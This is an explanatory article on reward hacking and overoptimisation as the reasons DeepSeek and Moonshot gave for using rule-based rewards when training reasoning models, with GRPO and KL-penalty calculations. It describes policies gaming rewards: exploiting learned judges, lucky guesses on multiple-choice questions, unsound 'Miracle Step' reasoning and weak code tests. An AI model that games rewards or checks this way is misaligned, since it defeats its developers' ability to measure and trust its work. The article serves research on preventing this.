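# Reward hacking as the reason for rule-based rewards in training reasoning models

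## How reasoning models are rewarded in training

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Its developers first train it to predict text and then improve it by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a procedure scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The procedure may be a short program that compares the final answer with a known solution, or a second neural network trained to judge responses. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, chose programs for reasoning tasks. One reason, according to its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is that neural rewards are open to exploitation in large-scale training.

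### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. For example, one training question is to find the probability of rolling a total of 9 or more with two fair dice. Ten of the 36 outcomes qualify, so the reference answer, which is the correct answer stored with the question, is 5/18.

The policy generates several responses to this question. It draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the responses differ. Some count the outcomes correctly and others miss a few. The reward procedure scores every response. In each training step, the algorithm then changes the policy's weights slightly to make the tokens of better-scoring responses more probable and those of worse-scoring responses less probable. The updated policy answers the next batch of questions, and the cycle repeats.

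Scoring has to be automatic because a training run can produce more text than people can read and mark. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step covered 32 questions with 16 responses to each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. That makes about 5.3 million responses, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long.

Most rewards also come only once, at the end of the response, and don't show which tokens earned them. In a long solution, one wrong step therefore receives the same credit or blame as the fifty correct steps around it. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that this sparsity makes it difficult to assign credit within a response.

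### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A reward of 1 means little on its own. On an easy question it is routine, and on a hard one it is a rare success that the policy should learn from. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), deals with this by training an extra network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1, does without that network and compares each response with the others to the same question. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

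$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread.

Suppose the policy answers the dice question 16 times and gets it right 4 times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The group mean is 4/16, or 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The 4 positive and 12 negative advantages sum to zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on which convention a program uses for the standard deviation. Dividing by 15 instead of 16 inside the formula gives +1.68 and −0.56.

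A correct response gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other responses to the same question are correct. If only one response in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

The division also removes the scale of the reward, which matters for learned rewards, meaning those that a trained neural network computes. If the network scores 4 of the 16 responses at 0.51 and the other 12 at 0.50, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as before. A difference of 0.01, which may reflect only a difference in wording, therefore affects the policy as much as the difference between right and wrong.

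To update the policy, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clip function limits how much a single round of updates can raise the objective. With ε at 0.2, making a correct response more probable raises the objective only until the response is 1.2 times as probable as before. The last term penalizes the policy's distance from an earlier model.

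### Five kinds of reward

Rewards differ in what they read and in what they return.

| Reward | What it reads besides the question | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based reward | The final answer and the reference answer, or program code and its tests | A fixed value for pass or fail, computed by a program |
| Outcome reward model | The response alone | One number for the whole response or its final answer |
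| Process reward model | The response, divided into steps | A number for each step |
| Model-based answer checker | The response and the reference answer | A judgement on whether the two agree |
| Generative reward model | One or more responses, often with a rubric | A written judgement, then a score or a preference |

All five can be used on the dice question. A rule takes the final answer from an agreed place, such as a box at the end of the response, and compares it with 5/18. In *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, the reward is +1 if a program finds the two answers equivalent and −1 if not. For programming tasks, the usual rule runs the code against a set of test cases. The quality of a rule-based reward depends on how many cases the rule covers. A literal comparison rejects 10/36, which equals 5/18. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*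 (2026) lists such missed correct answers among the reasons developers adopted trained models to assess correctness. A model-based answer checker compares the response with 5/18 and can accept 10/36, or a sentence that states the same result in words.

An outcome reward model has no reference answer, so it must detect a miscount from the question and response alone. Many papers call any reward for the final result an "outcome reward", including rule-based rewards, but an outcome reward model in the narrower sense is always a trained network. A process reward model scores the end of each step. If a response miscounts twice and reaches 5/18 by luck, the rule gives it full marks, but a good process reward model marks down both faulty steps. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of the solution before giving a verdict.

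*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an illustrative prompt for a short story about a bear who visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. This task is open-ended, with no single correct answer. A rule can count the words or confirm that a seal appears, but it cannot tell a good story from a dull one. An answer checker has no correct answer to compare the story with, and a process reward model has no steps to score that are right or wrong in the way a line of arithmetic is. That leaves an outcome reward model trained on people's preferences, or a generative reward model.

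Generative reward models often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the basic reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. A rubric for the bear story might give 0.2 for the trip to the beach, 0.3 for a friendship that develops through events, 0.2 for the return home and 0.3 for fresh language. A story that meets every criterion except the return home earns 0.8. Alternatively, the judge can give one overall score based on the whole rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the choice between the two methods as a trade-off between control and flexibility. The rubric may come from people or from a language model, and some generative reward models write their own criteria before they judge, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025).

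### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Each of these rewards stands in for something that nobody can compute directly, such as whether an argument is sound or a story is good. Reward hacking is raising the reward by exploiting flaws in how it is computed, without doing the task better. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game spins in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the course.

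Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call the reward in use and the true reward a hackable pair, over a given set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the reward in use while lowering the true one. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the three rooms equally. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot earns 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it never gives a higher score to a result the owner values less.

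So an incomplete reward can be safe when there are few choices. A language model is a harder case, because it picks responses at random and training can shift their probabilities by any amount. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy the same way. By that strict standard, almost any imperfect reward is hackable, so the practical concern is whether the model finds the flaw during training, and how soon.

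Overoptimisation is training against an imperfect reward past the point where true quality starts to fall. To detect it, researchers need a gold score, which is the best available measure of true quality, held out from training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fit a formula to the course of the gold score and explain why simple random error cannot account for a fall. If the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in reward is a real gain in quality, so quality keeps rising, though more slowly than the reward.

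A fall requires a different kind of error, and the usual explanation is error that grows as the policy changes. A reward model learns from a finite set of responses. As training proceeds, the policy produces responses less and less like them, and the reward model has to extrapolate, as Pan and colleagues put it. Optimisation makes the errors worse than chance would, because it favours the unfamiliar responses that the reward model overrates. A rule is not learned from data, so it avoids this problem, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) still count it as a proxy in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, because a check of the final answer ignores the reasoning that led to it.

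### The KL penalty

If a learned reward is reliable only near familiar responses, an obvious safeguard is to keep the policy there. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. (The reference model has nothing to do with the reference answer.) It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model would seldom write. Training then maximises

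$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

with the coefficient β as the price of distance.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the ideal policy gives each response its probability under the reference model multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the ideal policy makes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. Without any penalty, all the probability goes to the top-scoring response, so the policy loses its variety even if the reward is perfect.

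The formula also shows which exploits the penalty can stop. If a string of gibberish is a billion times less likely than a sensible answer under the reference model, it needs a reward 20.7β higher to become equally likely under the trained policy. Exploiting a flaw that rewards slightly longer or more flattering answers moves the policy very little from the reference model, so the penalty does little to prevent it.

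*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) included the KL penalty partly to keep the policy in the range where the reward is valid, and Ouyang and colleagues added it at each token to reduce overoptimisation of the reward model. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a theory for the practice. In this theory, a usable reward correlates with true quality on the behaviour of some starting policy, but optimisation can break that correlation. The paper recommends measuring distance with the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence.

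Researchers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty when training reasoning models. DeepSeek kept it for R1-Zero, but with a β of only 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited drift within each 400-step period but did not tie the policy to its starting point. *DAPO* drops the penalty, arguing that learning to reason at length is supposed to take a model far from where it began. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, lists several projects that also dropped it and others, including Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping it and periodically resetting the reference model, partly to protect against spurious reward signals.

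### Human feedback and the scalar reward model

Before 2025, the default reward for a language model was a single number from an outcome reward model, a practice inherited from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as a method for problems that are hard to specify, where people find it difficult to write down what makes an answer good but much easier to pick the better of two.

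Ouyang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote example responses, and the model learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a second language model, the reward model, learned to reproduce the rankings. Its output layer had been changed to give a single number as a score. Finally, PPO trained the first model to write responses that scored higher, subject to the KL penalty. The reward model is trained so that the gap between two scores, not their absolute level, reflects the odds that a person prefers one response to the other. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 to 88%.

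A reward model trained on human preferences can score any request on which people have preferences, and those were the requests that customers sent. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in the data of Ouyang and colleagues, while classification and question answering, which a program might have been able to score, made up about 18%. The release of ChatGPT then made RLHF famous, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the systems built with it. The paper also notes that the standard set-up holds four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. GRPO with a rule-based reward needs only the policy and the reference model.

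## What DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and similar reports gave as their reasons

DeepSeek explained its preference for rule-based rewards in three publications between December 2024 and September 2025, and its wording changed over that period. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a report on its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in January 2025, the same month as R1. Moonshot gave different reasons from DeepSeek's and kept a learned reward for mathematics.

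### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes a general chat model that shares its base model with R1. Its reinforcement learning covered coding, mathematics, writing, role-playing and question answering. DeepSeek used a rule-based reward where a program could check the answer, as in much of maths and coding. It relied on such rules "wherever possible" because it considered them "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", but the report includes no experiment to support that claim.

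A single learned reward model evaluated responses to the remaining questions. Some of these questions had a free-form reference answer, such as a sentence, and the model checked whether the response matched it. For questions with no reference answer, such as requests for creative writing, the model scored the response given only the question.

DeepSeek had already tried to limit reward hacking by training the reward model on preference data that contained both the final reward and the chain of reasoning leading to it. It stated that this reduces the risk "in specific tasks", but didn't name the tasks or measure the reduction. The idea is plausible because a preference label alone doesn't show why one response is better, so a reward model can learn to predict the label from length or formatting. Written reasoning ties the reward to stated reasons, although a model can also learn to write convincing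 reasons for a wrong score.

For open-ended questions, DeepSeek also had V3 judge responses itself, by voting, and used the results as feedback. It described this as a form of constitutional AI, in which a language model judges responses against written principles. As evidence that V3 was a capable judge, DeepSeek reported V3's scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two responses. V3 scored 87.0% with a single judgement and 89.6% with a majority vote over six. The best versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the comparison scored 86.7% and 88.7%, respectively. Voting helped most on reasoning, where V3's score rose from 84.3% to 89.2%.

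These figures measure accuracy on a fixed set of responses, but during training the policy shifts toward whatever the judge rewards. A judge that is wrong about one comparison in ten can therefore still be easy to exploit if its mistakes follow a pattern. Voting reduces random errors but not any bias that all six judgements share.

DeepSeek used different rewards for V3 and R1-Zero because the tasks differed, not because it changed its mind between the December and January reports. V3 had to write and converse as well as reason, while R1-Zero trained only on reasoning problems that a program could mark. Work on R1 was also well under way before V3 was finished, since DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to generate reasoning data for V3.

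### Two versions of the R1 report

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* explained in one sentence why R1-Zero used no neural reward model for either outcomes or steps. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* in September and gave the same reasons in firmer language.

| Point | January 2025 | September 2025 |
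|---|---|---|
| Claim about neural reward models | They "may suffer from reward hacking" | They are "susceptible to reward hacking" |
| Basis for the claim | "we find" | "our observation" |
| Where DeepSeek avoided them | In developing R1-Zero | In reasoning tasks generally |
| Cost of retraining them | "additional training resources" | "substantial computational resources" |
| Effect on the pipeline | Retraining complicates it | Retraining complicates it |

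The change in wording is small. "Susceptible" still means only at risk, and both versions present the claim as DeepSeek's own finding. The January version contains no experiment, example or training curve to support it. In a later passage on failed attempts, that version makes a much stronger claim, that a process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and cites Gao and colleagues on overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues studied reward models that score whole responses, so their results support a general concern about learned rewards but don't establish that hacking is inevitable when a model scores steps.

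The supplementary information to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives evidence from a run in which the reward for helpfulness rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, declined. That reward came from a model trained to judge helpfulness on non-reasoning questions. DeepSeek, however, used its claim to explain why it avoided neural rewards on reasoning tasks, and neither version shows a training curve for R1-Zero, or a similar model, with a neural reward for correct maths or code. The run therefore supports the claim by analogy. A reward model trained to recognise correct solutions might fail earlier or later than a helpfulness model, or in a different way.

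*Nature* published a peer review file alongside the paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team responded to the reviewers by toning down descriptions that made the model sound human and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety.

### How the three reasons fit together

DeepSeek's objections to using a reward model are closely connected, although it listed them separately: hacking, the resources needed for retraining, and a more complicated pipeline. When the policy starts producing responses unlike those the reward model learned from, the usual remedy is to collect judgements on the new responses and retrain the reward model. The resources used for retraining therefore go mostly towards preventing hacking. A team that uses rules, or trusts its reward model for a whole run, doesn't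 need to retrain.

DeepSeek did not say how much retraining a reward model would have cost, and its breakdown of R1's training costs does not list reward models separately. It trained its helpfulness reward model in a single pass over 66,000 pairs of responses, in batches of 256, or about 258 updates. Training a reward model once is therefore a small job compared with R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps.

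Training a reward model of this kind repeatedly costs more than training it once. If DeepSeek had retrained one every 400 steps, as often as it replaced R1-Zero's reference model, it would have needed about 26 rounds, 6,700 updates and 1.7 million newly labelled pairs. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair for the helpfulness model four times, so the labels alone would have required almost 7 million judgements. The whole R1-Zero run took 101,000 GPU hours, or $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Retraining could have added noticeably to that cost, but nothing DeepSeek published shows whether it would have been prohibitive.

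The pipeline objection is easier to assess because the supplementary information describes the software. One module generates responses, a second runs them through the reference model and any reward model, a third applies the rules, and a fourth updates the policy. After each stage that uses a model, the software moves that model out of GPU memory to make room for the next. The rule module needs no GPU memory for a model. Its checks can be slow, but the software runs them while the other modules are working, which hides most of the delay.

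Leaving out the reward model therefore removes one large network from the second module, since the helpfulness model had the same architecture as R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The module has to stay because the KL penalty still requires the reference model. DeepSeek also used the same framework with learned rewards later in R1's training, so a fixed reward model was clearly manageable. Retraining the reward model on new labels in the middle of a run would have been the serious complication, and both versions of the report name retraining as the source of the complexity.

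Rule-based rewards can also take a long time to compute. Guo and colleagues reported that long evaluation times had kept them from applying large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software projects, compared with 42.0% for V3. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition whose answers take almost no time to check, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 39.2%. The larger gain in mathematics suggests that a reliable rule is of limited use if each check takes too long, though other differences between the two fields may have contributed.

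### Tasks without a reliable signal

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on problems that rules could grade, but R1 was also meant to write, answer general questions and avoid harmful responses. For these tasks DeepSeek used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, although it had kept such models out of R1-Zero's training.

The *Nature* version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper lists reward hacking among the limitations of the approach. Guo and colleagues wrote that a model-assigned reward becomes easier to exploit as training continues, and that a reliable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. For tasks without a reliable reward, they used human annotation to create supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. They hoped that a robust reward model would solve the problem in future.

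DeepSeek was cautious about using preference-based rewards to train R1. About 200,000 of the 800,000 examples in R1's main supervised dataset covered non-reasoning tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. The final stage of reinforcement learning then lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues explained that more steps with the preference reward might lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero had trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps.

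Stopping early was probably the main safeguard, because a short run limits the total amount of optimisation in any direction. The KL penalty offered little protection of its own, since the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning used the same tiny coefficient as R1-Zero and the final stage kept most of the same settings.

Even so, the final stage had a large effect. R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 75.6% to 92.3%. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, so the finished model shows no sign of the decline seen in the hacking experiment. Some of the improvement on the two general benchmarks may come from preferences that GPT-4 Turbo and the helpfulness model have in common. Both benchmarks use GPT-4 Turbo to compare responses, and DeepSeek had labelled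 the helpfulness model's training data with a prompt in the Arena-Hard format. The final stage also included more than 1,000 steps without any preference reward, and the published scores don't separate their effect from that of the last 400.

DeepSeek also used a learned judge on reasoning problems, but outside reinforcement learning. To collect about 600,000 reasoning examples for supervised training, it generated several responses per question and kept the correct ones. For some questions that rules could not mark, *DeepSeek-R1* describes using V3 to judge the response against the reference answer. This puts much less optimization pressure on the judge than using it as a reward would. A mistaken judgement may let a bad example into the dataset, but the policy doesn't get thousands of chances to find more responses that produce the same mistake. DeepSeek's practice is consistent with an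 objection to prolonged training against a learned judge, but shows no objection to learned judges in general.

### Kimi k1.5 and the value function

Moonshot's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a reasoning model that works with images as well as text. The Kimi team emphasised that its framework was simple and did not use Monte Carlo tree search, value functions or process reward models. Monte Carlo tree search explores many branches of a partial solution and concentrates on the promising ones. Value functions, which PPO relies on to predict reward, also assess partial solutions, as do process reward models.

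*Kimi k1.5* describes training a reward model to decide whether a response agrees with a free-form reference answer, and using such a model for mathematics throughout reinforcement learning. The report does mention reward hacking, but as a reason to remove training questions with answers that are easy to guess. It therefore does not independently support DeepSeek's claim that neural reward models get hacked.

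The Kimi team kept its method simple because it thought long responses could replace a separate search algorithm. A conventional planning algorithm keeps a tree of partial solutions, and a separate critic decides which branch to extend. The team observed that the partial solutions and the critic's comments can all be written as text, so a language model can do the whole search in one response by trying a step, assessing it, and going back to try another. To leave room for this, the team raised the length limit during reinforcement learning to 128,000 tokens. It rewarded the final answer and, in effect, left the critic's job to the model being trained.

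As evidence, the Kimi k1.5 report cites the model's scores of 77.5% on AIME 2024, where OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4%, and 96.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, where o1 scored 94.8%. These results show that a model could reach the level of o1 without process rewards or a value function, but not that process rewards would have made Kimi k1.5 worse. Testing that would take a second run that differed only in the reward.

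The team also offered a hypothesis, which applied only to value functions. A model partway through a solution can continue with a correct step or a faulty one. A perfect value function would rate the faulty step lower, and training would discourage it. But a model that takes the faulty step, notices the error and still reaches the right answer has practised what long reasoning requires. If only the final answer earns a reward, the whole response gets credit, including the faulty step and its correction.

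To test this argument, suppose the model chooses each step half the time, and reaches the right answer 90% of the time after the correct step and 40% after the faulty one. Its overall success rate is 65%. A perfect value function gives the faulty step an advantage of 0.40 − 0.65 = −0.25. If the reward instead depends only on the final answer, and the average reward is subtracted, every step gets 1 − 0.65 = +0.35 in a response that recovers from the error and 0 − 0.65 = −0.65 in one that does not. Since 40% recover, the faulty step receives 0.4 × 0.35 − 0.6 × 0.65 = −0.25 on average, the same as with the value function.

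In this simple case, final-answer rewards discourage the faulty step as much as a perfect value function does. They encourage it in responses that recover, but the failures outweigh those. Under both methods, the penalty shrinks as the model gets better at recovering. The equality won't be exact in a real training run, which has a limited number of samples and larger updates. The hypothesis fails as an argument about average credit, but it could still hold for reasons the example leaves out.

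A more modest objection is that value functions are inaccurate in practice. The supplementary information to DeepSeek-R1 gives this as a reason for using GRPO. A value model has to predict the final reward from an unfinished response, but later steps in a long chain of reasoning may revise or contradict earlier ones. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, too, so training and storing it takes a lot of compute and memory. Kimi k1.5 also reports a significant gain in efficiency from leaving it out.

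DeepSeek compared PPO, which uses a value model, with GRPO on a set of maths problems, using a language model of 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's λ parameter was at its usual setting of 0.95, but came close to GRPO when λ was 1.0. λ controls how much the credit for a token depends on the value model's predictions for later parts of the response. At 1.0, the algorithm does not use those later predictions and compares the reward the response actually earned with a single prediction. The improvement fits the view that the intermediate predictions were poor, but it does not directly support the Kimi team's stronger suggestion that accurate ones would also do harm.

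Removing the value function does not address reward hacking in the usual sense, because a value function only estimates a reward that some other procedure computes, and that reward keeps its flaws. A process reward model, by contrast, produces scores that the model is trained to maximize. The Kimi team gave simplicity as its reason for not using process reward models.

### The reasons and the evidence compared

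| Report | Date | Reward used | Reason stated | Evidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | December 2024 | Rules where possible; a learned reward model and the model's own votes elsewhere | Rules resist manipulation; reasoning in the preference data reduces hacking | Accuracy of V3 as a judge, without a test of hacking |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | Rules for reasoning; reward models for general requests | Hacking, cost of retraining, more complicated pipeline | None for hacking |
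| *Kimi k1.5* | January 2025, revised June 2025 | Rules and tests; a trained checker for free-form answers | Simplicity and efficiency; exploration, for value functions only | Benchmark results; a hypothetical case for exploration |
| Guo and colleagues | September 2025 | Rules for reasoning; reward models for general requests | Hacking, cost of retraining, more complicated pipeline | One run in which the helpfulness reward rose and programming results fell |

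R1 tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a rule that rewards the share of words in the target language. It tested this smaller part of its reward more directly, by training a model of 7 billion parameters with and without the rule. The supplementary information reports that the model mixed languages more and more as training continued without the rule. Adding the rule kept the language consistent and maths results about the same, but coding results fell slightly. DeepSeek kept the rule despite this loss because people find the output easier to read.

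## Rule-based rewards and the ways they fail

R1-Zero's rewards came entirely from programs, so the policy had no learned reward to exploit. But programs also make errors. A program may reject a correct response (a false negative), which then earns no reward, or accept a wrong one (a false positive), which lets the policy earn rewards without solving the task.

### R1-Zero's reward and training run

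The reward had two parts, accuracy and format. On maths questions, a boxed final answer that matched the reference earned 1 and anything else earned 0. On programming problems, software compiled the code and ran the tests. The format part rewarded the model for writing its reasoning between a pair of tags, but neither part judged the reasoning itself. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the two parts had equal weight.

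Suppose the format part was also worth 1. A correct answer to the dice question then earns 2 with the tags and 1 without them, and a wrong answer with the tags also earns 1. At first, the policy gains as much from learning the tags as from solving the problem. Once every response has the tags, the format part adds 1 to all 16 rewards and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean, so only accuracy affects what the policy learns.

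DeepSeek's reasoning questions included about 26,000 in maths, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The science questions were all multiple-choice. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. Programming contest websites don't publish their official tests, so DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test cases. DeepSeek discarded cases that known correct submissions failed, then selected cases that known incorrect submissions failed.

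DeepSeek optimised R1-Zero against a rule for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each without a visible decline in performance. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a single attempt, and a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The score jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens.

AIME is a favourable test for such a rule because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has only a one in a thousand chance of being right. But AIME scores, like the reward, depend only on the final answer, so they can't show whether the reasoning became less sound. The reward also did little for qualities it didn't measure. R1-Zero scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 87.6% for the finished R1.

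### Correct answers that rules reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, measured how often rules misjudge maths answers. They ran three widely used matching programs on responses to questions from four training datasets and used GPT-4o's judgements as the standard. On a sample of 200 responses, GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators.

When a program accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. However, the programs accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and only 78% on the Skywork-OR1 dataset. A program may reject 90° when the reference answer is 0.5π, or 180 minutes when it is 3 hours. Most of these datasets were meant to be easy for rules to check, so the programs would probably make more errors on datasets that were not.

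The checking programs miss a larger share of correct answers as models improve. One recognised about 92% of correct answers from models distilled from R1, and a larger share from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers often take more complex forms.

GRPO can penalize a correct response that the rule wrongly rejects. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct, but the rule rejects two of them because of how they write the answer. The six accepted responses each get an advantage of +1.29, while the two rejected ones get −0.77, the same as the eight wrong ones. The policy may learn to write answers in the form the rule accepts, which does no harm. But on a hard question with only one correct response, a false negative makes all 16 rewards zero, and the policy learns nothing from the correct response.

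To estimate how much false negatives harm training, Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice. One run used a matching program alone, and the other had a small language model recheck the answers the program rejected. The average score on six maths benchmarks was 55.1% with the program alone and 58.3% with the second check. False negatives also distort benchmark scores. Before training, the model scored 25.7% on the Minerva Math test when a program marked its answers and 39.0% when GPT-4o marked them.

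### Guesses and unsound reasoning

A rule that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a correct solution. On a question with four options, a policy that guesses at random gets 4 of 16 responses right on average. When it gets 4 right, each lucky guess has an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct solution to the dice question in the earlier example. Careful reasoning still gets more reward on average than guessing if the policy can solve the question, but if it can't, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses.

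The Kimi team excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions before training Kimi k1.5. For each remaining question, the team asked a model to guess the answer without any reasoning, and removed the question if any of eight guesses was correct. DeepSeek also excluded proofs, but kept its 22,000 multiple-choice science questions.

Suppose each guess has the same independent chance of success. If that chance is one in four, at least one of eight guesses will be right 90% of the time, so the filter removes most such questions. It removes about half of them if the chance is one in twelve, and fewer than 1% if the chance is one in a thousand. The Kimi team reported that using eight guesses removed most of the easily hacked questions, but didn't publish a comparison of training with and without the filter.

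A model can easily "guess" the answer even to a question with many possible answers if it has seen the answer before. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained on final answers alone. Human annotators examined solutions that reached the correct answer and found six kinds of unsound reasoning. Some solutions generalised from a few cases, and others divided by an unknown without checking that it wasn't zero. In a "Miracle Step", the correct answer simply appeared after a confused or irrelevant derivation.

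To find out why, the researchers made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other kinds of unsound reasoning. The researchers suspect the model memorised some answers during its original training, but the evidence is only a correlation.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model reached the correct answer at least once on about 58% of the AIME 2024 problems, but it did so with sound reasoning on only 26.7%. This gap overstates how often a typical rewarded response is unsound, because lucky answers are likely with so many attempts. If there were 1,000 possible answers, 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

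Stronger models also reach correct answers by unsound reasoning. On 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning, GPT-5 used unsound reasoning for 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 8 of 27, and o4-mini for 12 of 25. The questions were chosen for being difficult in this way, so these rates do not apply to maths in general.

Mang and colleagues then replaced the final-answer rule with a learned reward that grades the reasoning against a rubric. The number of Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, and the share of AIME problems with at least one sound solution rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The new reward wasn't reliable either, since 17.6% of the solutions with its top score were still unsound. The comparison shows that rewarding reasoning can reduce these errors, but not that training on final answers made them more common than they were in the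 untrained model.

### Weak tests and tampering

For code, the reward is only as reliable as the tests. The Kimi team had its model generate 50 test cases for each contest problem, then ran 10 correct submissions on every case. A case was valid if at least 7 of the 10 submissions gave matching results. The problem entered the training set if at least 9 of the 10 passed all the valid cases. Out of 1,000 sampled problems, about 614 needed only a simple comparison of outputs. The team built generators that produced at least 40 valid cases for 463 problems, and 323 problems entered the training set.

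These thresholds ensure that correct programs usually pass, so they mainly prevent false negatives. Using many test cases makes it harder for wrong programs to pass, but the Kimi team didn't describe directly testing whether they do. DeepSeek tested this by selecting cases that caught incorrect submissions.

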